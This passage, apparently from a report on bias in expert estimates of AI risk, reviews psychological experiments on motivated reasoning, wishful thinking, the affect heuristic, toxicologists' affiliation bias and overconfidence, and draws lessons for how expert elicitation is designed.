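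In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Afterwards, each adviser gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a figure set by independent experts. The experts' figure was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

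The advisers' pay made no detectable difference to this gap, though with only 56 advisers the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Advisers paid a flat fee gained nothing from a high or low price, but their private valuations also leaned towards their clients' interests. Taking someone's side was enough to shift a belief, and a rule that only stops risk assessors from owning shares in AI companies would not remove that kind of attachment.

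The advisers knew they were biased but underestimated by how much. In a third experiment, the sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuations by $1.1 million, but their valuations were $2.4 million above the experts' figure. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.6 million, but they were $2.6 million too low. An expert who declares a conflict of interest and says he has allowed for it may also have underestimated its effect.

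### Comfort against the cost of error

Kunda explains how a wish influences a judgment, but she doesn't estimate the size of the distortion. Economists have tried to do so by treating a belief as something with benefits and harms. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker describe people who feel better now if they expect a good future, but who make worse decisions if their expectations are wrong. Such people are best off with beliefs that are somewhat too optimistic.

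A simplified version shows why. With *p* and *b* as before (the probability without the wish and the probability believed), let *d* = *p* − *b* be the distortion in percentage points. Suppose each point of distortion brings comfort worth *v*, and the cost of error grows with the square of the distortion, since small errors rarely change a decision and large ones often do. The expert's net benefit is then

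v × d − ½ × c × d²,

where *c* measures how much errors cost the expert personally. This is greatest when d = v/c.

Suppose the evidence supports 10% and *v* is 1. If *c* is also 1, the expert believes 9%. If errors do a fifth as much harm (*c* = 0.2), the expert believes 5%, and if they do a tenth as much (*c* = 0.1), the formula gives a belief of zero. Some distortion remains however large *c* is, because the first small step away from the evidence brings comfort and does almost no harm.

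The model therefore predicts large distortions when experts suffer little from their own errors. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk fit that description because the event may be years away or never happen, a panel's average hides each member's contribution, and other people would bear most of the losses from a bad estimate. A trader who loses her own money whenever she is wrong should be less biased, even if her hopes are just as strong.

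The formula can't describe a conscious choice, because someone who knew that the evidence supported 10% couldn't sincerely believe 5%. It also has no plausibility constraint, so it can produce a belief of zero that no informed expert could justify to himself. Kunda suggests that a larger penalty for error could have the opposite effect. People who stand to lose more if a cherished belief is wrong may think harder about how to justify it and so find better arguments for it. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested which effect was stronger. The lawsuit and valuation experiments paid only one or three dollars for accuracy, so they can't show what a large penalty would do.

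### Eight findings and three conclusions

An invented example shows how a small bias at each step can change what an expert believes. Three experts start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. They then read eight findings, four of which should each double the odds of danger and four of which should each halve them. An expert who weighs them all correctly doubles the odds four times, halves them four times, and ends at 10%.

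The second expert hopes the system is safe. He accepts the four reassuring findings in full but finds some fault with each of the worrying ones, so he multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each instead of 2. The third hopes the system is unsafe and treats the reassuring findings in the same way, dividing by 1.5 instead of 2.

| Expert | Each danger finding | Each safety finding | Final odds of danger | Final probability |
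|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wish either way | × 2 | ÷ 2 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Hopes the system is safe | × 1.5 | ÷ 2 | 1 to 28 | 3% |
| Wants it to be dangerous | × 2 | ÷ 1.5 | 1 to 2.8 | 26% |

The last two experts have read the same eight findings, and one thinks danger almost eight times as likely as the other does. Yet none of their individual judgments looks unreasonable. A single danger finding should raise the probability from 10% to 18%, and the hopeful expert raises it to 14%. If a colleague challenged him, he could point to a real weakness in the test. He would find it harder to dismiss all four danger findings as worthless, which would bring his estimate below 1%, because he would have trouble believing that himself.

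He could also reach a low estimate without discounting any evidence. If he stopped reading after three findings, two reassuring and one worrying, and weighed all three correctly, he would end at about 5%.

More evidence could push the experts' estimates further apart. With eight findings on each side instead of four, and the same small discounts, the hopeful expert would end at 1% and the other at 53%, while a reader with no preference would still be at 10%.

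## Does wanting an outcome change the probability people give it?

People judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, but that doesn't mean they give a higher probability to events they hope for. Unlike a judgment of how convincing an article was, a forecast can be proved wrong, and someone who was too hopeful will be both mistaken and disappointed. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) therefore treat wishful thinking, which they call the desirability bias, as a separate question from motivated reasoning in general. They found "surprisingly thin" evidence for the bias in experiments that tested it directly, although most people take it for granted.

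### Why a correlation proves little

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Soccer fans and professional investment managers also tend to expect the outcome they want. Wishful thinking is one possible explanation, but others fit just as well. Some people may have supported a candidate because they expected him to win. Others may have read something, such as a report that the candidate was thoughtful, that made them both like him more and rate his chances higher.

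The same problem arises with AI. A researcher who concludes that advanced AI is dangerous may join a safety organisation for that reason, while one who thinks the danger is small may be happier at a company that builds it. In a survey, experts' estimates would then match their employers' interests, even if what the experts wanted had no effect on their estimates.

Forecasts that are too hopeful on average are also weak evidence that wanting an outcome makes people overestimate its probability. People may underestimate their risk of a disease just because they don't know what causes it. And if they can influence an outcome, wanting it is a legitimate reason to think it more likely, since a runner who badly wants to win will train harder. Krizan and Windschitl therefore counted only experiments in which researchers varied what people wanted and people had no control over the result.

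### Marked cards

The psychologist Marks devised the standard experiment in 1951. She showed children packs of cards, told them what share of each pack were picture cards, and asked whether they expected to draw one. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it won a point, and none did if it lost a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, the students expected to draw the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them.

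In a later article, *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), Krizan and Windschitl count 30 experiments in their review, most of them games of chance like this one. The results depended heavily on what the researchers asked participants for.

| Type of answer | Chance events, such as card draws | Other events, such as contests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction | 14 experiments, odds ratio 2.26 | No experiments |
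| Probability or confidence rating | 9 experiments, g = 0.01 | 7 experiments, g = 0.20 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the wish made no difference. A ratio of 2.26 is roughly the difference between predicting a card 40% of the time and predicting it 60% of the time. The other measure, g, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. (The averages omit two of the 14 prediction experiments, including Marks's, whose effect was far larger than any other. They also omit two of the seven experiments on contests and similar events. Neither of those found a significant effect, so 0.20 may be slightly too high.)

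People who wanted a card were more likely to predict it, but they didn't give it a higher probability. This may be because the experimenter had just told them that five of the ten cards were marked, so they already knew the probability was 50%. The result shows that a small wish doesn't make people misstate a probability they already know, but it is much weaker evidence about experts who have to work out a probability from incident reports and benchmark scores.

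Incentives for accuracy made little difference to the predictions. The odds ratio was 2.09 in the five experiments that paid people to be accurate or urged them to be, and 2.31 in the seven that did neither. But with so few experiments, the true ratio with incentives could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.2, so incentives might still reduce the bias considerably. Krizan and Windschitl think it is premature to conclude that incentives have no effect.

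### Guessing in a hopeful direction

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed a "biased-guessing" account of the difference between predictions and probabilities. In this account, people assess the evidence fairly, but when they have to guess, they tend to guess the outcome they want.

They began with a stricter version of the card experiment. Fifteen students each saw 30 packs of ten cards and predicted which of two markings would be drawn from each pack. Drawing a particular marking could win the student a dollar, lose them a dollar or do nothing, regardless of their prediction. Each correct prediction earned a separate 25 cents. A computer announced the stakes and recorded the answers so that the experimenter couldn't give hints. Students predicted the marking 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% of the time when it was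 worth nothing, and 38% of the time when it would cost them a dollar. The effect was largest for packs with five cards of each kind, where any prediction is a guess.

The researchers then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Again, students stood to win or lose a dollar if a particular answer was correct. They chose that answer 58% of the time when it would win them money and 52% when it would lose them money. This gap of about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, whereas the gap for cards in the same experiment was 26 points. Most students know something about whales and lions, and they apparently relied on that knowledge when answering.

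The bias returned when the questions were so hard that students had no basis for an answer, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. They chose the profitable answer 48% of the time and the costly one 31%. This fits the account, although the bias was not significantly larger on these questions than on the ordinary ones in the same experiment.

Two further experiments changed how students answered about the cards. In the first, some students made predictions and showed the usual large gap, predicting a marking 72% of the time when it would win them money and 38% when it would lose them money. Others placed a marker on a line running from certainty about one marking to certainty about the other. Their average positions were 53% for a winning marking and 48% for a losing one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. In the second experiment, every student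 gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" about each card, and only the hunches favored the marking that would win them money.

If people tend to guess that the outcome they want will happen, randomness should increase this bias, because it makes any prediction feel more like a guess. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this by racing toy cars down a sloping board. They randomly assigned students to a blue or a yellow team, and a student whose cars won often enough could choose a snack. Before each race, the students examined the two cars and predicted the winner.

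When the cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win in 75% of races, and students on the blue team did so in 43%. When the yellow car looked clearly faster, the figures were 85% and 83%. Wanting a car to win therefore mattered mainly when the evidence was balanced. Some races took place on smooth tracks, others on a course full of bumps and posts that often sent a car off line. The students recognised that chance played a larger part on the rough course, but their bias was, surprisingly, about the same on both.

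The researchers got a different result from an online game in which two robots competed to collect coloured squares. The gap in estimates between the two robots' supporters was about 13 points when the better collection always won, and about 20 points when the result depended partly on a random draw. Across all of their studies, randomness had no reliable effect. Biased guessing may still explain the card results, but people's estimates also favoured the outcome they wanted in races and games where chance played almost no part.

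### Contests without a known probability

In real contests, people have to estimate the probability themselves. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, showed 269 students a recording of a close college basketball game. A coin toss assigned each student to a team, and the student got a candy bar if that team won. The researchers stopped the recording with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was a point behind.

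They asked some of the students which team would win. Of those on the red team, 76% predicted a red win, compared with 26% of those on the white team. They asked the other students which team was *more likely* to win. Anyone who thinks red is more likely to win should also predict red, so the two questions should get the same answer. But among these students, 71% of those on the red team and 69% of those on the white team chose red, so the bias almost disappeared.

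The effect of students' wishes didn't disappear in a second contest, an obstacle race between two athletes. When Park and colleagues asked who would win, 82% of students named the athlete assigned to them, and about two-thirds did when asked who was more likely to win. After answering, the students also gave probabilities as percentages. Their wishes raised these percentages for the race but had no significant effect on them for the basketball game.

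Experts can also give predictions that contradict their own probabilities. Park and colleagues cite a study by Milkov of oil industry forecasts, in which many of the experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they gave it less than a 30% chance.

The seven older experiments on events other than games of chance are just as mixed. All asked for probabilities, and four found a significant bias. In two, Price divided people into teams for a darts contest, and each side rated its own chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other side did. In another, Klein promised people $15 if a particular contestant won a contest to estimate numbers of dots. The prize raised their estimates of that contestant's chances only if they had heard that the contestant had won the first round. This fits Kunda's plausibility constraint, because a first-round win gave people a way to justify their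 hopes.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu found no bias when people stood to win a lottery ticket if a stock market index moved by a certain amount. But they had also promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and some participants' comments suggested that this prize made them more careful.

### Attention without a reward

A reward also draws attention to an outcome, and attention alone may make the outcome seem more likely. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2007) examined this possibility in *Predicting World Cup results*. During a World Cup, they asked people how likely various teams were to win their next games, and promised each person money if one randomly chosen team won. People gave their assigned team a higher probability of winning than did people who would be paid if its opponent won.

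The researchers then repeated the study without the money. They made one team stand out instead, and people's estimates for that team rose by about as much as they had with the reward. Bar-Hillel and colleagues conclude that the first result may have had nothing to do with desire. Their finding also casts doubt on the evidence from the darts contest and the obstacle race, because people probably think more about the side they belong to.

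Attention can't explain everything, however. In the 2010 card experiment, a marking that would cost a student a dollar must have stood out at least as much as one worth nothing. If attention had been the only influence, students should have predicted the costly marking at least as often. Instead, they predicted it 38% of the time, compared with 50% for the marking worth nothing.

For an expert at an AI company, attention and desire are likely to shift risk estimates in the same direction. An engineer who spends all day working on her company's safeguards may think of them first when she estimates the chance of a disaster, and she would also like them to work. Either could lead her to give a low estimate, and the World Cup study shows that attention alone can be enough.

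### Fans with strong preferences

A candy bar or a dollar may be too small to make people care much. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied people who already cared a great deal. They had 386 American football fans predict game results every week of the 17-week 2008 season. The fans earned small payments for accuracy and could see how well they were doing.

In every week of the season, the fans predicted a win for their favourite team at least 60% of the time, and for other teams about half the time. As the season went on, they became better at telling which games their favourite would win, so they were learning something from experience. But their bias towards predicting too many wins for their favourite was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

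Massey and colleagues found that fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for their favourite team than for other teams. The difference was still 16 points after they controlled for the bookmakers' forecasts, the team's record and the fan's familiarity with the team. The bookmakers' forecasts are a good check because they reflect most of what anybody knew about a team's chances before the game. But the fans had chosen their own teams, so this is still a correlation, though a carefully controlled one. Each week the researchers also asked half the fans how much they wanted their team to win, and these fans were more optimistic in the weeks when they wanted it more. However, the researchers asked this after the fans had made their predictions, and having just predicted a win may have led fans to say they wanted it more.

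Fans might also predict a win out of loyalty without believing it. *Is Optimism Real* (Simmons and Massey, 2012) tested this by offering participants either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. About half of the 770 participants predicted a game involving their favourite team. These fans picked their own team 81% of the time for $5 and 76% of the time for $50. Bookmakers favoured those teams in 54.5% of cases, so unbiased fans who knew the odds would have picked their own team about that often.

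The difference in results between the two payments was small enough to be chance, although a few fans may have given up a loyal answer for the larger sum. Simmons and Massey also looked separately at people who said that they had been extremely motivated to be accurate, that they genuinely believed the team they picked would win, and that they would be more surprised if it lost than if it won. Even in this group, fans picked their favourite team more often than neutral participants did. This is good evidence that many of the fans were sincere, but it concerns predictions, which the other experiments show are more open to bias than probabilities.

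### When dread raises the estimate

Almost nobody wants an AI catastrophe, so wishful thinking should make people underestimate the chance of one, but several experiments have found that people can also be too pessimistic about outcomes that matter to them. In two of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's games of chance, people gave slightly lower probabilities to the outcomes that would earn them money. In an experiment by Krizan and Windschitl, people stood to earn more if a teammate beat an opponent in a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances on easy subjects such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, apparently because they forgot that the opponent would find those hard too.

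People may also lower their expectations to protect themselves from disappointment, or because they feel that confidence tempts fate. They can do this without having noticed anything discouraging in the evidence.

Other researchers have looked at whether people judge an outcome to be more likely because it is severe. Park and colleagues mention a group of studies on pessimistic forecasts, including one by Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009). A common explanation in this work is that underestimating a danger can do more harm than overestimating it. A villager who underestimates the chance that a dam will burst may drown, while one who overestimates it may move her furniture uphill unnecessarily, so she has a reason to lean towards the higher figure. Bilgin (2012) proposed instead that people think losses are more probable than gains because losses are easier to imagine, which would be a cognitive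 bias similar to availability.

Vosgerau's rival explanation is that people with something at stake feel tense or excited and mistake this feeling for a sign that the event is likely. Both good and bad outcomes would then seem more likely than outcomes people don't care about. De Molière and Harris (2016) repeated the earlier work directly and also tested the idea in new ways, but neither approach supported it.

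The explanations make different predictions about the same estimate.

| Explanation | Hoped-for outcome | Dreaded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wishful thinking | Seems more likely | Seems less likely |
| Protection from disappointment | Seems less likely | Seems more likely |
| Unequal costs of error | No clear prediction | Seems more likely |
| Misread tension or excitement | Seems more likely | Seems more likely |
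| Attention | More likely if it stands out | More likely if it stands out |

Fearing a catastrophe therefore doesn't necessarily lead an expert to underestimate its probability. A safety researcher may want AI to be safe and still give a high estimate because she thinks about the danger every day or because underestimating it seems worse than overestimating it.

### From students to experts

The clearest practical lesson is to ask experts for probabilities, as structured elicitation already does, instead of asking whether something will happen. Wording also matters, because people asked for a "hunch" lean further towards their hopes than people asked to assess the evidence. A facilitator who tells a hesitant expert to go with a gut feeling may therefore increase the bias.

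Asking for a probability may reduce wishful thinking less among AI experts than it did among the students who drew cards. Nobody can tell an expert what proportion of AI systems will cause a disaster, and the evidence often supports more than one answer. The toy-car races suggest that wishes have the most influence in that situation. Krizan and Windschitl also think people restrain their hopes when they expect someone to check a forecast. The students knew they would soon learn the result, but an expert who estimates the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years can expect no check for a long time.

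Even where researchers have measured a bias in stated probabilities, its size is hard to apply to AI risk. Most of the contests were fairly even, so the estimates were near 50%, while many estimates in AI risk models are far lower. Suppose wanting an outcome raises an estimate from 50% to 55%. If the effect always adds five percentage points, an estimate of 5% would become 10%. If it multiplies the odds by the same factor instead, 5% would become only about 6%. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth, or whether the effect would appear at all for rare events.

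It is also unclear whether experts would be more or less biased than the students. Experts' stakes are far larger and last for years, and the evidence from football fans suggests that strong preferences can survive a whole season of contrary results. But many experts are used to giving probabilities and defending them to colleagues, while most of the students were new to the task. Researchers can't randomly assign scientists to careers at AI companies the way they can assign students to teams, so the experiments that best isolate the effect of a wish have used much weaker wishes than those an expert on AI risk may have.

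## Why do people who like a technology rate it both safer and more useful?

People who rely on the affect heuristic judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power tends to think that accidents are unlikely and that the electricity is valuable, while someone who dislikes it tends to doubt both. This effect doesn't require a reward, whereas the students in the card and racing experiments wanted an outcome because it would win them a dollar or a snack.

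### Risk and benefit in the world and in the mind

Since 1978, several surveys have found that people tend to rate technologies they consider riskier as less beneficial. They see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and fairly low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and fairly low in risk. But one rating need not follow from the other. The benefit of roller blades is fun, for example, and the risk is a collision with a car. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue that across real technologies, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Useful things may be dangerous or safe, but societies tend to ban dangerous things that have little use.

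Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways and found it robust. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high. But feelings weren't the only possible explanation. A person rating the risk of X-rays might subtract the benefits first and report only the net risk. The two ratings would then move in opposite directions even if feelings played no part. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test the role of feeling.

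### Ratings against the clock

Weighing pros and cons takes longer than having a feeling, so if people rely on feelings, hurrying them should strengthen the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as bicycles and chemical plants. For each rating, 28 of the students had 5.2 seconds before the computer began to beep, and the other 26 had no time limit.

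The results depend on how one calculates the correlation. A correlation of −1 would mean that benefit ratings fall in perfect step as risk ratings rise, and 0 would mean no such pattern.

| Correlation between risk and benefit | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Across items, using the group's average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across items, for each student separately (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
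| Across students, for each item separately (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The correlations in the top row are the most impressive and the least informative about bias. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so these figures describe the general reputation of the items. They also include real differences, since solar power probably is both safer and more useful than cigarettes. Without those two items, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.62. (The middle row already leaves them out.)

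An expert panel on AI most resembles the bottom row, because several people judge the same thing, so differences between technologies can't produce a correlation. Among students with a time limit, those who thought alcohol riskier also tended to think it less beneficial (a correlation of −0.71), but among students without one the correlation was 0.07. Without a time limit, only cars and mobile phones showed a statistically significant inverse relation, and the correlation for nuclear power was −0.07. People with time to think may therefore show little of the effect.

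The experiment was small, though, and the hurried students were only about a second faster per rating. Alhakami and Slovic had found stronger correlations for many of the same items without a time limit. Finucane and colleagues suggest that the American participants in that earlier study may have rushed because the ratings were part of a longer session. Experts can face similar pressure. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, each expert had to make about 50 estimates.

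### Changing one rating to move the other

In the second experiment, 219 students at the University of Oregon read a short passage about each of three technologies: nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. One group read about high risks, another about low risks, a third about high benefits and a fourth about low benefits. The students rated both risk and benefit before and after reading. If a general feeling drives both ratings, reading that a technology's risk is low should also raise the rating for its benefit, even though the passage doesn't mention benefits.

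The low-risk passage on nuclear power described federal inspectors and a good safety record. After students read it, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The passages moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

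*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of passage, each about either risk or benefit, had the predicted effect on the other rating.

| What the passage described | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
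| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had few benefits rated it less beneficial, but no riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. In the original experiment, low-benefit passages about nuclear power and food preservatives didn't raise risk ratings either.

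The word "beneficial" may explain part of the pattern. The American participants rated how beneficial each technology was to society as a whole, and a sensible person might count accidents against that. News about risk would then change the benefit rating even if feelings played no part. This can't explain why praise for a technology's benefits lowered its risk rating, but the high-benefit passage on nuclear power may have given readers another reason to lower it. The passage mentioned that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and people might infer that something so widely used can't be very dangerous.

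The replication therefore provides good evidence that information about either the risk or the benefit of a technology changes judgments of the other, and weaker evidence that feelings are the reason. Neither experiment tested whether the passage changed the second rating by changing how people felt. Efendic and colleagues cite work by Keller and others in which photographs of flooded houses raised people's estimates of risk, which supports the affect heuristic. They also cite a 2021 study in which risk judgments depended more on what people could recall than on how they felt, and work in which Raue and others did not find the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit.

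### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists know far more about the harm chemicals do than the students did, and many of them work for companies that make chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and found that those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, a difference the paper called an affiliation bias.

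The clearest difference was over whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study shows that it does in animals. Only 22% of the industry toxicologists surveyed agreed that we can, compared with 49% of those in universities and 53% of those in government.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same question to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and to 312 British toxicologists in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). They also asked both groups whether an animal's reaction to a chemical is generally a reliable guide to a human's.

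| Survey and employer | Agree that animal reactions are a reliable guide | Agree that cancer in animals means cancer in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68% | 42% |
| Canada, universities | 72% | 58% |
| Canada, government | 68% | 56% |
| Britain, industry | 52% | 30% |
| Britain, universities | 37% | 39% |
| Britain, government | 50% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests about as much as their Canadian colleagues did, and more than British academics did, but they trusted the tests less when the tests found cancer. People in the death penalty experiment treated unwelcome studies similarly. The toxicologists also had a ready scientific objection. About 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate human risks because some cancers appear only at very high doses.

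The same answers could come from different starting beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal test flags 80% of the chemicals that cause cancer in people and 20% of those that don't. A toxicologist who thinks one chemical in ten causes cancer should give a flagged chemical a 31% chance of causing it. One who thinks four in ten do should put the chance at 73%. The two can agree on how reliable the test is and still disagree about a positive result. The calculation doesn't show whether the first toxicologist's lower starting figure came from experience or from working for a chemical company.

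The surveys can't settle this, because people weren't assigned to their employers at random. Only about a third of members replied in Canada and Britain, and the gap between industry and universities on the cancer question is small enough in each country to be due to chance. Women made up 38% of the British academics but 23% of the industry toxicologists, and women gave higher risk ratings for 27 of the 29 hazards. British academics also rated suntanning and alcohol as riskier than industry toxicologists did, even though most chemical employers have little to gain from suntanning. Some of the difference is probably due to gender or general outlook.

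### Does expertise weaken the inverse relation?

These surveys provide only indirect evidence because they didn't include a benefit rating for each hazard. The Canadian toxicologists who gave higher risk ratings across 38 hazards were less likely to agree that chemicals have improved our health more than they have harmed it (correlation −0.34). But that statement itself compares benefit with harm, so a negative correlation is unsurprising.

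In a technical exercise in the Canadian survey, the toxicologists read laboratory results for two real chemicals, identified only as B and E, so they were unlikely to have feelings about either one. Those who saw more danger in the world generally were still somewhat more likely to judge B a probable human carcinogen (correlation 0.19) and to rate E as more toxic (0.24). Their general outlook seems to have slightly affected how they read technical evidence, though some may have had sound professional reasons for caution.

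Training changes many beliefs about risk. For 36 of the 38 hazards, Canadian toxicologists were less likely than the public to choose "high risk". Yet much the same attitudes went with high risk ratings in both groups, which suggests that expertise lowers overall concern more than it changes which attitudes go with it. Efendic and colleagues also mention a 2020 study by Skagerlund and others that linked the inverse relation to cognitive reflection, the ability to question a first, intuitive answer. Toxicologists may know a lot about hazards without being especially good at this.

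### What people see in AI

With AI, the same ability can produce both the benefit and the danger. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. An expert who thinks the system is very good at this should, other things being equal, give higher estimates of both benefit and risk. An inverse relation between the two estimates would therefore give more reason to suspect bias than it does for solar power and cigarettes.

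Surveys can detect a link between perceived risk and perceived benefit only if they measure the two separately. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans to place themselves on a seven-point scale from "risks definitely outweigh the benefits" to "benefits definitely outweigh the risks". Somebody who expects AI to cure diseases and cause disasters might choose the middle, and so might somebody who expects it to do very little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, avoids this problem by asking four questions about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks, so people can rate both high or both low.

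*LLMs for health* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that a single feeling drives both ratings. It reports that people who had used AI chatbots, and people with more trust in institutions, saw greater benefits in using chatbots for health questions. Greater perceived risk was instead associated with more education and left-wing politics. If one feeling controlled both ratings, the same characteristics should mostly have been associated with higher ratings of one and lower ratings of the other. But this is only an indirect test, since ratings can be strongly correlated even when the best predictors of each are different.

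Public opinion about particular uses sometimes fits the older pattern. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a representative German survey in which Brauner and colleagues asked about 71 tasks that AI might perform. Respondents saw having AI decide legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit to society, which may reflect a dislike of AI judges or a fair assessment of them.

These four studies are about the public. For experts, the most useful figure would be the correlation between risk and benefit estimates among experts judging the same AI system, because it would exclude differences between systems. Even a strong negative correlation might not indicate bias, since experts who know of a good safeguard could reasonably expect both less harm and wider use.

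### A shortcut that a motive can feed

These experiments mostly fit a mental shortcut, although decision analysts have classed affect as a motivational bias. The Oregon students had nothing to gain from nuclear power being safe, and reading one paragraph was enough to change their ratings. Time pressure also strengthened the inverse relation. In five seconds, it should usually be easier to consult a feeling than to build a persuasive case for a conclusion one wants, as Kunda describes.

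A stake in a technology can still lead someone to like it. An engineer who joins an AI company may grow fond of its product because she works on it with people she likes, and that fondness may lower her estimate of its risks and raise her estimate of its benefits. If she sold her shares, she would lose the financial motive but probably still like the product. A colleague could be just as fond of it because it once helped his sick father. Their estimates might be identical, and we could tell that a stake had influenced hers only if we knew how she came to like the product.

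### Asking one person for both numbers

The affect heuristic distorts judgments most when someone subtracts estimated harm from estimated benefit. In the following invented example, three experts estimate an AI system's benefit and harm in millions of dollars a year. The first has no feelings about the system, and the other two let their feelings shift each estimate by a fifth.

| Expert | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
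|---|---|---|---|
| No feeling either way | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| Likes the system | 120 | 64 | +56 |
| Dislikes the system | 80 | 96 | −16 |

If the expert who dislikes the system had misjudged only the harm, they would still have estimated a net benefit of +4. Their estimate is a net loss because they modestly overestimated the harm and also modestly underestimated the benefit.

If different people estimate benefit and harm, one person's feeling about the technology can't enter the calculation twice. This helps less if both groups come from the same company or the same circle of critics, because they may share the feeling. If one person must estimate both, the organisers can ask for defined quantities, such as hours of work saved and successful attacks per year, instead of ratings of how "beneficial" or "risky" a system is. This at least stops the expert from counting the same accident in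 both estimates.

Briefing material also affects risk estimates. In the replication, a single passage about benefits lowered the average risk rating by more than half a point out of ten. Experts who have just read a company's account of what its new system can do for medicine may give lower estimates of how often criminals will misuse it than they otherwise would.

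## Are overconfidence and optimism errors of thinking or products of desire?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's catalogue lists overconfidence as a cognitive bias and optimism, as another name for wishful thinking, as a motivational one. The evidence only partly supports this division. "Overconfidence" covers three different errors, and desire may contribute to any of them. Some apparent optimism can also arise without anyone making a mistake.

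### Three ways to be overconfident

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three is overestimating her performance. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she is overplacing herself. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, and people usually show it by giving estimates with ranges that are too narrow.

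Optimism about events is different from overconfidence. An engineer can expect her company's AI system to be safe without having a high opinion of her own judgment. A pessimist can also be overprecise, for example by insisting that the chance of a disaster is between 39% and 41%.

### Hard quizzes and easy ones

If people overrate themselves because they like to feel clever, they should do so on easy and hard tasks alike. In Moore and Healy's theory, whether people overrate or underrate themselves depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be easy and she gets 9. She knows only that it went well, so she reasonably guesses a score between 5 and 9, say 8. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, say 7. She has underestimated her own score and still thinks she beat the others.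 If the quiz is hard and she gets 1, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 2 for herself and 3 for everyone else.

Moore and Healy studied overconfidence in 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes and earned money for estimating scores accurately as well as for scoring high.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Believed lead over another participant, minus the real lead |
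|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

The students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but ranked themselves too low on those same quizzes. A wish to feel clever can't easily explain both results. They also got no better at estimating their scores over the 18 rounds, so a lack of learning isn't good evidence of a motive.

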